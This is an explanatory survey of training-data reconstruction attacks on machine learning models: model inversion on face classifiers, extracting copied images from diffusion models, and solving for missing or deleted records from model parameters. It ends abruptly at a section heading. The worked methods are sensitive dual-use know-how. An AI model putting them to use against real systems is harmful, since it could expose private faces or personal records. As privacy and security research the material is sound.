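# Training-data reconstruction attacks on machine learning models: from trained neural networks to kernel methods

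## What is a training-data reconstruction attack?

A training-data reconstruction attack recovers training examples from a trained machine learning model. The attacker either reads the model's parameters or sends it inputs and records the outputs. A successful attack produces copies, often slightly noisy, of records that the model's developer never released. Most research on these attacks uses images, because a viewer can compare a recovered image with the original at a glance.

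Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on patients' scans, keeps the scans private and publishes the model. The published file contains only a long list of numbers, but Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed on a small scale, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, that training images can be recovered from such a file. They trained a network to tell animals from vehicles on 500 photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour images, and recovered dozens of the photographs in recognisable form using only the network's numbers.

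### What training leaves in a model

A *training set* consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its correct label. An image input is a list of pixel values, and a CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. The model is a function Φ(θ; x) that turns an input x into an output, and its *parameters* θ, also called weights, are the numbers adjusted in training. The *loss* L measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, Haim and colleagues used the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ))) over the training set. Each term is close to zero when the output is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label, and it grows when the sign is wrong.

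The *gradient* ∇L lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. The networks in the CIFAR10 experiment were trained for a million such steps.

The loss is a sum over training examples, so its gradient is too. Each training step therefore adds a sum of terms, one per training example, to the parameters, and the final parameters equal the starting values plus all these updates. This is why the final parameters might still contain information about individual examples, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone can separate the terms.

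### The definition, and the attacks next to it

Researchers agree more on the general idea of reconstruction than on its exact meaning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ten attacks on image models in *SoK* (a label for security conference papers that systematise a field), presented at USENIX Security. They found no accepted definition or way of scoring results. Under the definition they propose, a reconstruction algorithm takes a target model and some declared extra knowledge, and returns a dataset of the same size as the one it is trying to recover. Without the size requirement, an attacker could output every possible combination of pixels, which would include the training set. The attacker may generate extra images and choose from them, as long as the choice makes no use of the training set.

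Wen and colleagues count some methods as reconstruction that others exclude. In the narrower sense, which Haim and colleagues use, the output has to be an actual training example. That separates reconstruction from three related attacks:

- In *membership inference*, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it.
- In *model inversion*, the attacker searches for an input that the model confidently assigns to a class, which gives an impression of the class and may match no training image.
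- In *gradient inversion*, the attacker obtains a single update from a training run and works out the data behind it. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, in another *SoK*, treat it as a critical threat to federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server.

Membership inference is the easiest of these to confuse with reconstruction. Someone with a perfect membership test could, in principle, reconstruct the training images by testing every possible image, but the CIFAR10 format allows 256 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 7,400 digits. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which membership inference works but reconstruction does not. The publisher of a table of random bits divides each row into pairs and reveals only whether the two bits in each pair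 differ. Anyone who holds a full row can use the published data to tell, almost without error, whether that row was in the table. But nobody can guess noticeably more than half the bits in any row from the published data alone.

The gap between membership inference and reconstruction narrows when the attacker has a manageable list of possible records. Levi and Dagan (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that an accurate enough membership test yields reconstruction if the adversary designs the data distribution. The adversary makes a finite list of possible records, the training set is drawn from that list, and the adversary tests every entry. Kaplan and colleagues had already questioned whether this kind of success counts as extraction, since the attacker supplies much of the answer.

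Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, make a similar point with the Mona Lisa. If every large image collection contains the painting, an attacker who "recovers" it from a model has learned nothing from the model. They therefore compare the attacker's output z with the real training set S and also with a fresh dataset T from the same source. A training procedure is safe by their standard if, for every attacker,

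Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ,

where ε and δ are small allowances. The Mona Lisa matches both datasets and so counts for nothing, whereas a private citizen's photograph would match only S. Cohen and colleagues doubt that any single definition covers every case, and they offer this one as a sufficient condition for protection.

### What the attacker holds

The practical threat from an attack depends on what the attacker needs beforehand. With *white-box access*, the attacker can read the model's parameters, as anyone who downloads an open model can. With *query access*, also called black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can use these queries to build a copy of the model and then attack the copy. Wen and colleagues tried this and found that several attacks, especially the stronger ones, did better with the real parameters.

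Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* that an attack published by Loo and colleagues in the same year assumes the attacker has all of the model's *starting parameters*, the values before training. This is a strong assumption for a network trained from scratch, because the starting values are random numbers that a developer has little reason to publish. It is more plausible for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because the existing model is often public.

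An attacker may also know some of the training data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training record except one. This deliberately pessimistic assumption suits tests of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. They present evidence that, in their setting, even this attacker may be unable to reconstruct the missing record without knowing the model's starting parameters.

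The exact number of training examples matters less. Haim and colleagues need only an upper bound, because they optimise at least twice as many *candidates* as there are training examples. A candidate is a point that the attacker adjusts to try to match a training example. Surplus candidates can end up as duplicates or noise.

Finally, the attacker may have *prior knowledge*, meaning whatever they know about the data in general. This can range from the permitted pixel values to a set of images from the same source. Wen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows that the training images are faces from one who has other pictures of the person shown. Even weak prior knowledge can determine whether an attack succeeds. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that without prior knowledge, the equations behind the attack of Haim and colleagues have infinitely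 many solutions, some of them far from the true data.

| Attack family | Access to the model | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Parameters, or queries plus similar images | A target class |
| Recovery of one missing record | Final parameters | All other records; in practice also the starting parameters |
| Recovery from final weights | Final parameters | An upper bound on the number of records; the pixel range |
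| Recovery from starting and final weights | Parameters before and after training | A very wide network, for the theory to hold |
| Querying a kernel method | Queries only | The kernel function; many unlabelled inputs to submit |
| Gradient inversion | Current parameters and one update | A view of the training process |

### Kernel methods keep the data in the formula

Training data influence a neural network's parameters θ, but the formula for a new prediction contains only θ and the new input. *Kernel methods*, an older and mathematically simpler family of models, work differently.

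They begin with a *feature map* φ, which turns an input into a longer list of numbers called features. For an input of two numbers, x = (a, b), one choice is φ(x) = (a², √2·ab, b²). The *kernel* measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

In the example, this equals (aa′ + bb′)², so a computer can get the kernel value without computing the features. This shortcut is essential when there are infinitely many features, as there are for the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). That kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.

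The model is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Suppose gradient descent starts from w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a combination of the training examples' features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so after any number of steps w still has the form Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Putting this into the model gives

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula another way, through the representer theorem. This classical result guarantees the form for a model that minimises a loss plus a penalty on the size of w. The numbers αᵢ, called *multipliers*, are the weights of the individual training examples in the sum. In kernel regression they come from a system of linear equations, α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points, y holds the labels,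 I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In kernel density estimation, which estimates how likely different inputs are, every multiplier is 1/n.

The formula contains the training points x₁, …, xₙ in full. Anyone who evaluates it directly has to store every example whose multiplier isn't zero. With a Gaussian kernel, f is a sum of bumps and dips, each centred on a training image. If a developer keeps the formula on a server and releases only its outputs, the attacker must find points and multipliers that reproduce those outputs.

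### How researchers score a reconstruction

Researchers testing an attack have the training set, so they can compare each recovered image with the real ones. The simplest measure is pixel distance, usually the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. A uniform change in brightness can make this distance large even though the picture looks the same, so Buzaglo and colleagues subtract each image's mean pixel value and divide by its standard deviation before matching images.

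The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes closer to what a viewer notices. It compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. If the patches have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, the score is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)),

averaged over all patches, with small constants a and b that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Some papers report the dissimilarity DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2 instead, which is 0 for identical images.

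A reconstruction is usually considered good if its SSIM is above 0.4, or equivalently if its DSSIM is below 0.3. This threshold has no theoretical basis. Buzaglo and colleagues adopted it because reconstructions scoring above about 0.4 looked to them like the original images, and they say that no such metric fully agrees with human perception.

The score also depends on which images the researchers compare. Haim and colleagues ran their attack 100 times with 1,000 candidates per run, then searched all 100,000 outputs for the best match to each of the 500 training images. The matches are good evidence that the weights contain the images, but much weaker evidence of what a real attacker would obtain, because the search uses the training set. The definition of Wen and colleagues rules out that kind of selection.

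Barzilai and colleagues count *mutual nearest neighbours*. A reconstruction and a training image form a pair only if each is the other's closest match, so one blurry output can't count as a match for several training images. But the closest match may still be a poor one. In one of their experiments on celebrity faces, 50.8% of the training images had a mutual nearest neighbour, but only 3.4% had one with a DSSIM below 0.3. The percentage of images "reconstructed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether a DSSIM threshold was applied.

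Average similarity scores can also mislead. Wen and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. DeepDream, which adjusts an image until the classifier detects a class in it, produced poor faces but an average SSIM of 0.346. Revealer, which steers an image generator trained on other faces, produced far more convincing faces but scored lower, at 0.162. DeepDream's outputs were also the nearest match for only about 7% of the training images. An attack can get a high average score by producing many versions of a few pictures, so Wen and colleagues report this share, called *coverage*, alongside similarity.

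An attacker cannot compute any of these scores, because they have no training set to compare with. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) reconstructed natural images from random starting points, using small networks with at most one hidden layer. Some of the results looked like valid training images but had never been in the training set, and they concluded that an adversary could not tell which were real.

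## What can be recovered from the outputs of classifiers and image generators?

In model inversion, the attacker chooses a class, such as one employee in a company's face-recognition system, and starts from a blank or random image. They compute how slightly brightening each pixel would change the class score, adjust all the pixels to raise the score, and repeat until it stops rising. This is gradient descent on the input x, with the parameters θ held fixed.

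Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the method to faces in 2015, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained three small face-recognition models on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, using seven photographs of each person for training and keeping three back. Each image had about 10,300 pixels. The attack began with every pixel at zero and minimised

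cost(x) = 1 − p_c(x),

where p_c(x) is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that x shows person c. It ran for at most 5,000 steps and stopped early if 100 steps brought no improvement.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk tested whether the reconstructions were recognisable by matching each one to one of five photographs, or answering that the person was not among them. For softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, they answered correctly 75% of the time, against just under 20% for random guessing. The two networks with hidden layers gave fainter and blurrier faces, and workers did worse on those, though still at least twice as well as chance. The target's photograph in each line-up was one of the three not used in training, so the experiment tested whether a reconstruction showed the right person, not whether it copied a training photograph.

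Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access. With only query access, the attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and recording the score, which takes about two queries per pixel for every step. Fredrikson and colleagues found that this took about a minute for softmax regression but estimated 50 to 80 days for a single experiment on either of the larger networks.

### Why the result is usually a class representative

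Softmax regression is simple enough to show what the search finds. The model holds one list of weights w_c for each person c and computes the score ⟨w_c, x⟩. As in a kernel method, weights trained from zero are a weighted sum of the training examples:

w_c = Σ αᵢxᵢ,

with positive multipliers for person c's own photographs and negative multipliers for everyone else's. To raise p_c, the attacker moves x in the direction w_c − Σ p_k w_k, where the sum runs over all the people k in the model. The result is a blend. It contains all seven photographs of the target added together, with parts of other people's photographs subtracted, and the search has no means of separating the seven. If the class held only one photograph of the target, that photograph would dominate the blend and the output would come much closer to a real training image.

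Deep networks have no such formula, but the aim of the search is the same. An attacker who knows only the class y and the model f can at best infer

p_f(x | y) ∝ p_f(y | x) · p(x),

as Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Secret Revealer*. Here p(x) is the plausibility of x as an image of the relevant kind, for example as a face, and p_f(y | x) is the model's confidence in the class. Neither factor refers to individual training examples. A photograph taken years after training could score higher than every photograph in the training set. Wen and colleagues report that some researchers therefore reject model inversion as a reconstruction attack, because it yields only one representative sample per class.

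The privacy risk of recovering a class representative depends on what the class contains. A typical picture of a truck doesn't reveal whose truck the developer photographed. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a good representative shows that person's face to an attacker who may have started with only a name. It is still not a specific training image, unless the class has a single photograph or several nearly identical ones.

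### Searching inside an image generator

The 2015 method fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran it against three face classifiers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded for almost none of the celebrities. It produced meaningless patterns that the classifiers still assigned to the intended person. When images have thousands of pixels, most of those that score well look nothing like a face.

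Their remedy was to search only among images that look like faces. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of other people. A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how realistic an image looks. The attacker then adjusts z instead of the pixels, and minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log p_c(G(z)).

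The first term penalises unrealistic images, the second penalises images that the target classifier does not assign to person c, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack ran from five random starting points for 1,500 steps each and kept the result with the highest confidence.

Success rose to between 28% and 46%, depending on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also tried the GAN without the target classifier, and none of the faces it generated matched the target person. The GAN supplied only general information about faces, so the resemblance to a particular person must have come from the classifier.

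Later attacks keep this design but use better generators. The usual high-resolution version, Plug & Play Attacks (PPA), draws many random codes z and keeps those with the highest target score. It then optimises these codes while randomly transforming the images generated from them, and keeps the results whose scores stay high under such transformations, as Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidently Wrong*.

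Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why the generator helps so much. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's classification loss with respect to the pixels. In their experiments g looked like noise, and its alignment with the changes a generator can make was only slightly better than that of a random direction. Now let J be the matrix that describes how the image G(z) changes with each number in z. The gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg, so a step of size η changes the image by approximately

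−η JJᵀg.

For any g, this change is a combination of changes the generator can make, so the parts of g that would only add pixel noise largely drop out.

Their own attack, AlignMI, removes more of the noise by averaging the gradient over 50 randomly altered copies of the current image. The better of its two versions crops, flips and slightly rotates the copies. On a classifier trained on FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, this version raised PPA's success rate from 81.5% to 93.8%.

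### How many of the successes show the right person?

To compute these percentages, researchers train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as a success if this classifier identifies it as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that the second classifier accepts many faces that look nothing like the target. For 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data, they showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, next to four real photographs of the target, and asked whether it was the same person. Five of these combinations appear below.

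| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ (public photographs) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |

This happens because two classifiers trained on the same photographs for the same task tend to make the same errors. The attack searches for images that the target classifier accepts, and some of these exploit its errors, as the meaningless patterns of the 2015 method did, although they now look like faces. Ho and colleagues tested whether a second classifier shares these errors, using the PPA reconstructions that did not show the target person. It still assigned 89% of them to that person, compared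 with under 1% of ordinary photographs of unrelated people.

Gemini also makes mistakes. When Ho and colleagues used human judgements as the reference, Gemini wrongly accepted 15% of the failed reconstructions and the standard classifier 44%. The human check covered a small sample from ten set-ups, so it confirms that the standard measure is inflated but not by exactly how much. The 93.8% for AlignMI comes from the standard measure and is probably too high as well. Even by the stricter measure, several attacks produced the right face more than 70% of the time when the generator was trained on the same collection of photographs.

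Low success rates can also be misleading. Zhang, Lan and colleagues multiplied an ordinary classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes no prediction and removes no information, since anyone with white-box access could reverse it. Yet PPA's success rate fell from 90% to 56%. The rescaled model assigned near-maximal confidence even to unfamiliar faces, so the search reached that level far from the target and had almost no gradient left to follow. A failed inversion may therefore reflect the limits of the search more than a lack of information in the model.

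### Are "training-like" images training images?

Generator-based attacks usually need public images that resemble the private ones. Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (AISTATS 2026) remove this requirement in *TLDR* ("training-like data reconstruction"). Their attacker has the trained classifier but no similar images, ready-made generator or record of the training process.

An earlier version of the work, Suhail and Sethi (2024), *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, gives the full objective. The attacker trains a new generator, which receives random numbers and an encoded class label, to minimise a weighted sum of nine terms:

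- Two terms reward images that the classifier assigns to the intended class.
- Two more penalise similarity among the images in a batch, because the generator could otherwise produce one successful image over and over.
- Two repeat the class terms on slightly altered copies of each image.
- One penalises the size of ‖∇_θ L(f_θ(x), y)‖, the gradient that the image would produce if it were used for further training.
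- The last two keep pixel values between 0 and 1 and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Suhail and Sethi use the altered copies and the gradient penalty to steer the generator towards the training data. They expect a classifier to be more confident on its training images than on random inputs that receive the same label, and more stable when those images change slightly. They also expect training images to produce small gradients, because training has already reduced the loss on them.

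Suhail and Sethi tested the method on convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and on CIFAR10. The training sets held between 1,000 and 60,000 images for digits and clothing, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the other two. The reconstructions got worse as the training set grew. They describe some of the CIFAR10 reconstructions as imperfect but say these capture the semantic structure of the class.

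None of this shows that the generator returned particular training images. A classifier that works well is also confident and stable on new images of the same kind, so those images produce small gradients too. The objective separates natural-looking images from arbitrary ones much better than it separates training images from unseen ones. A related paper, *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024), describes the goal as producing data similar to the training set and shows the outputs beside "representative" training images.

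In the 2026 paper, Suhail and colleagues add SSIM scores between reconstructions and training samples and report high similarity. For simple data such as digits, however, almost any well-formed 7 resembles one of several thousand training 7s. A more informative test would compare the reconstructions with a fresh dataset, as the definition by Cohen and colleagues requires. There is stronger reason to think that the attack of Haim and colleagues recovers actual examples, because it relies on equations that tie the weights to individual training images.

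### How a diffusion model can return a copy

Image generators are more direct targets than classifiers. Their developers train them to output images like those in the training set, so an attacker may get a training image just by asking. Most current generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. In training, the developer takes an image x, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

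x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t falls from 1, where the image is clean, to 0, where only noise remains. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. In text-to-image models, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. This embedding guides every prediction (*Finding DoRI*, 2025).

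The loss is an average over the training images, so an image that occurs 100 times counts 100 times. If the copies have similar captions, the network can reduce its loss by learning to return that image for those captions. Different starting noise should then lead to the same picture, whereas with an ordinary prompt it leads to different ones.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), usually cited as Carlini et al., Nasr, Hayes and colleagues built an attack that uses this difference. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million captioned images. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they flagged the group as a likely copy of a training image. To avoid matching pictures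 that shared only a grey background, they cut each image into 16 tiles and compared two images by the pair of corresponding tiles that differed most.

They then checked the flagged images against the training set. A generated image counted as a copy if its pixel distance from the original was at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). By this rule they found 94 copies, and manual inspection brought the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. A new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count, because it was not close to any single training photograph.

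They also attacked Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, and small models trained on CIFAR10.

| Model | Images targeted | Scale | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Most duplicated | 350,000 captions, 500 outputs each | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | Outliers | 10,000 training images | 0 |
| Imagen | Most duplicated | 1,000 captions, 500 outputs each | 23 |
| Imagen | Outliers | 500 training images | 3 |
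| 16 models trained on halves of CIFAR10 | None in particular | About 1.05 million outputs in total | 1,280 |

For Stable Diffusion this comes to about one copy per 3,200 captions, even among the most-duplicated images. The attack is much better at recognising copies than at producing them. Nasr and colleagues could pick out 50 of the copies with no false positives, using only the agreement among outputs. But they assume that the attacker already knows captions from the training set, and they used the training set itself to search for duplicates.

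### Duplication and outliers

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. That figure exaggerates the role of duplication, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately searched among duplicated images after earlier studies had found that models were far more likely to memorise duplicated examples.

The outlier experiments tested whether an image must be duplicated in the training data to be memorised. An outlier here is an image whose embedding is far from those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours in the training set. The three outliers extracted from Imagen each occurred only once in its training data, so a model can memorise an image without duplication. The same method extracted no images from Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Imagen also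 copied duplicated images more often, for 2.3% of captions compared with 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, but this comparison is less fair because the Imagen figure covers only the 1,000 most-duplicated captions, where copying should be most common, while the Stable Diffusion figure covers 350,000.

The CIFAR10 experiment measured how many training images the models reproduced, not whether an outsider could identify the copies. These models take no prompts, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this makes them harder to attack, because an attacker can't steer them towards a memorised image. Nasr and colleagues therefore compared all the outputs directly with the training set, which a real attacker could not do. Plain pixel distance failed because almost any picture of a blue sky is close to many others, so they counted an output as a copy only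 if it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's 50 nearest alternatives. They found 1,280 such images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

Image generators may leak more about their training data as their image quality improves. As generated images improved during training on CIFAR10, the success rate of a membership inference attack rose from 7% to nearly 100%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

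### What has changed since 2023

Removing duplicates from the training set has not stopped image generators from copying training images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude fewer network evaluations. It also found "template verbatims", which the earlier attack could miss. These are copies that leave a training image largely intact but vary part of it. A simple distance test can overlook them because detecting them requires finding the original and masking the part that differs. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates.

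Explanations have since shifted from the dataset towards how the model uses a prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation to the embeddings produced by CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) derives a warning sign from *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique in which the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference. Researchers also disagree about where the copies are stored. Some have tried to trace them to particular neurons, but *Finding DoRI* concludes that memorisation is not local. If so, deleting a few neurons is unlikely to remove a copied image permanently.

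Less is known about how often image generators copy their training images. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorised and ten for Midjourney v6, a commercial generator. These are lists of known cases, not the results of equally thorough searches, so they don't show that Midjourney copies less. Much of the recent research still relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because many of its copied images have already been matched to the prompts that produce them. Such verified pairs remain scarce for SDXL, a larger successor. To test its method on SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* first fine-tuned the model on 51 prompt-image pairs from Webster's work so that it would memorise them. The results therefore don't estimate how often the released SDXL copies images from its original training set.

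## How can one missing record be computed when the others are known?

An attacker who has the model's parameters and already knows nearly all of the training data can calculate what is missing, rather than search for outputs that look right, as model inversion and prompting do. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied the extreme case in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their attacker, the *informed adversary*, knows every training record except one, how the developer trained the model, and the final parameters.

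Hardly anyone outside the developer's own organisation would know every record but one, and Wen and colleagues set the attack aside because the scenario is so uncommon. The attack is mainly useful for auditing. A developer holds all the records, so it can attack its own model, treating each record in turn as the missing one. An attacker who knows less about the data cannot do better than the best possible informed adversary, so whatever protects a record from that adversary also protects it from weaker attackers.

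### Solving for the record in a linear model

For simple models the attack needs only algebra. A *generalised linear model* computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the input's entries plus an intercept b, and passes it through a fixed function g to get a prediction. In least-squares regression g leaves the score unchanged, and in logistic regression, where the labels are 0 and 1, g turns it into a probability.

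Let the *residual* rᵢ be the prediction for record i minus its label. With the usual loss for each of these models, the gradient of record i's loss is rᵢ for the intercept and rᵢxᵢ for the weights. Many developers also add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights small, and its gradient is λw. At the minimum the total gradient is zero:

Σ rᵢ = 0 and Σ rᵢxᵢ + λw = 0.

The attacker can compute every term in these sums except those of the missing record (x\*, y\*). Let R be the sum of the known residuals and V the sum of the known residuals times their inputs. The missing residual must be −R, and the rest follows:

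x\* = (V + λw)/R and y\* = g(⟨w, x\*⟩ + b) + R.

Suppose a developer fits a straight line, without a penalty, to the points (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The line has slope 1 and intercept 2/3. The attacker knows the line and the first two points.

| Record | Prediction | Residual | Residual × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 8/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Sum of the known terms | | 4/3 | 4/3 |
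| Missing record, by subtraction | | −4/3 | −4/3 |

Dividing the missing record's last entry by its residual gives the input, 1. The line predicts 5/3 at that input, and the residual is −4/3, so the label is 5/3 + 4/3 = 3. The same calculation works with a million known records. It also works for images with 3,072 pixels, because each extra pixel adds one unknown and one equation.

### When the equations do not have one answer

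The method depends on knowing the other records. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, uses a nearly trivial model to show that different datasets can produce the same parameters, in which case no attacker can tell from the model alone which dataset the developer used. Wynne objects to attributing every failed reconstruction to a weak attack, since the model may be the cause.

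In the example above, the answer is no longer unique if the attacker knows only (0, 0). The equations then fix the sum of the two missing residuals and the sum of each missing residual times its input, which gives two equations for four unknown numbers. The true pair, (1, 3) and (2, 2), satisfies them, but so does the pair (1, 8/3) and (3, 10/3), which gives the same line.

Even when only one record is missing, the attacker cannot recover it if it lies exactly on the fitted line, because its residual is zero and it adds nothing to either sum. For example, fitting a line to (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1) gives the same result as fitting one to (0, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 5). Records that the model fits badly are therefore the easiest to recover. A small residual also makes the attack less reliable when training stops slightly short of the minimum, because the attacker divides by the residual, which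 magnifies the error from the leftover gradient.

### Two versions of the model in place of the other records

An attacker who has two versions of the model may not need to know the other records. Suppose a person asks a company to delete their data, and the company retrains the model without it. An attacker who saved the old parameters now has two models whose training data differ by one record. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can expose the person who asked for deletion.

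For linear regression, write the weights and the intercept as one list β, and add an entry of 1 to the end of each input. Let β⁺ and β⁻ be the parameters before and after the deletion, and let C be the sum of xxᵀ over the original training inputs, plus any penalty term. Then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − ⟨β⁻, x⟩) · x,

where (x, y) is the deleted record. The right-hand side is a multiple of the deleted input, and the last entry of that input must be 1, so dividing by the last entry gives x.

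In the three-point example, deleting (1, 3) leaves the slope at 1 and lowers the intercept from 2/3 to 0. The matrix C has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3), and multiplying it by the difference (0, 2/3) gives (2, 2). Dividing by the last entry, 2, gives (1, 1), so the deleted input was 1. That entry is also the amount by which the label exceeds the new model's prediction of 1, so the label was 3.

A real attacker doesn't know C, because it depends on the private data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same population. Its overall scale cancels when the attacker divides by the last entry. On income data from the American Community Survey for three US states, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from penalised linear regression. A leading membership inference attack on linear models of the same data did little better than guessing. So even when a single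 simple model reveals very little about a person, an attacker can recover that person's whole record from the difference between two such models.

The company in these experiments deleted records perfectly, by retraining from scratch, so perfect deletion does not protect against this attack. For logistic regression and support vector machines, another family of linear classifiers, the relation holds only approximately. Bertran and colleagues still reconstructed many deleted records closely. On support vector machines with random features, however, their attack did only about as well as a simple baseline that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

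### Training a second network to read the parameters

The algebra rarely works for neural networks. Many networks fit their training data so closely that each record's gradient is near zero at the end of training, and subtracting the known gradients leaves almost nothing from which to compute the missing record. The record affected the parameters earlier, over many training steps that the attacker did not see.

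Balle and colleagues therefore learn the relation between record and parameters from examples. The attacker collects public images z₁, …, z_K of the same kind as the missing one and proceeds in three stages:

1. For each zᵢ, train a *shadow model* on the known records plus zᵢ, with the same settings and starting parameters as the target model. This produces K lists of final parameters, each paired with the image that was added.
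2. Train a *reconstructor network*, which receives a list of parameters and returns an image, to reproduce zᵢ from the parameters of shadow model i.
3. Give the reconstructor the target model's parameters. Its output is the guess at the missing record.

They tested the attack on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR10 and obtained close reconstructions of the missing images. Their main measure was mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. They compared each reconstruction's error with that of the most similar image the attacker already had. A reconstruction with a lower error cannot simply be a copy of one of the attacker's images.

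The reconstructor fails when the shadow models start from different random parameters than the target did. This is probably because changing the starting parameters alters the final ones far more than changing one image among thousands does, which hides the missing image's effect. A developer can therefore block this version of the attack by not publishing the starting parameters.

The same approach works on tables of personal data. Cherubin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security*, attacked logistic regression models that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The attacker trained 100,000 shadow models, then fitted a separate predictor for each missing feature. Each predictor gave a range designed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

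The ranges averaged about 15 years wide for age and 11 hours wide for weekly working hours. The best single guess at a person's age was off by 4.7 years on average, compared with about 14 years for guessing the median age of the known records. With differentially private training (at ε = 5), the attack did no better than guessing that median. For ordinary logistic regression, these figures understate the exposure, since the exact solution returns the record itself when training has reached the minimum. The ranges are more useful where no exact solution exists, because an attacker can use them to judge how far to trust a guess.

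### Why the reconstructor fails on ReLU networks

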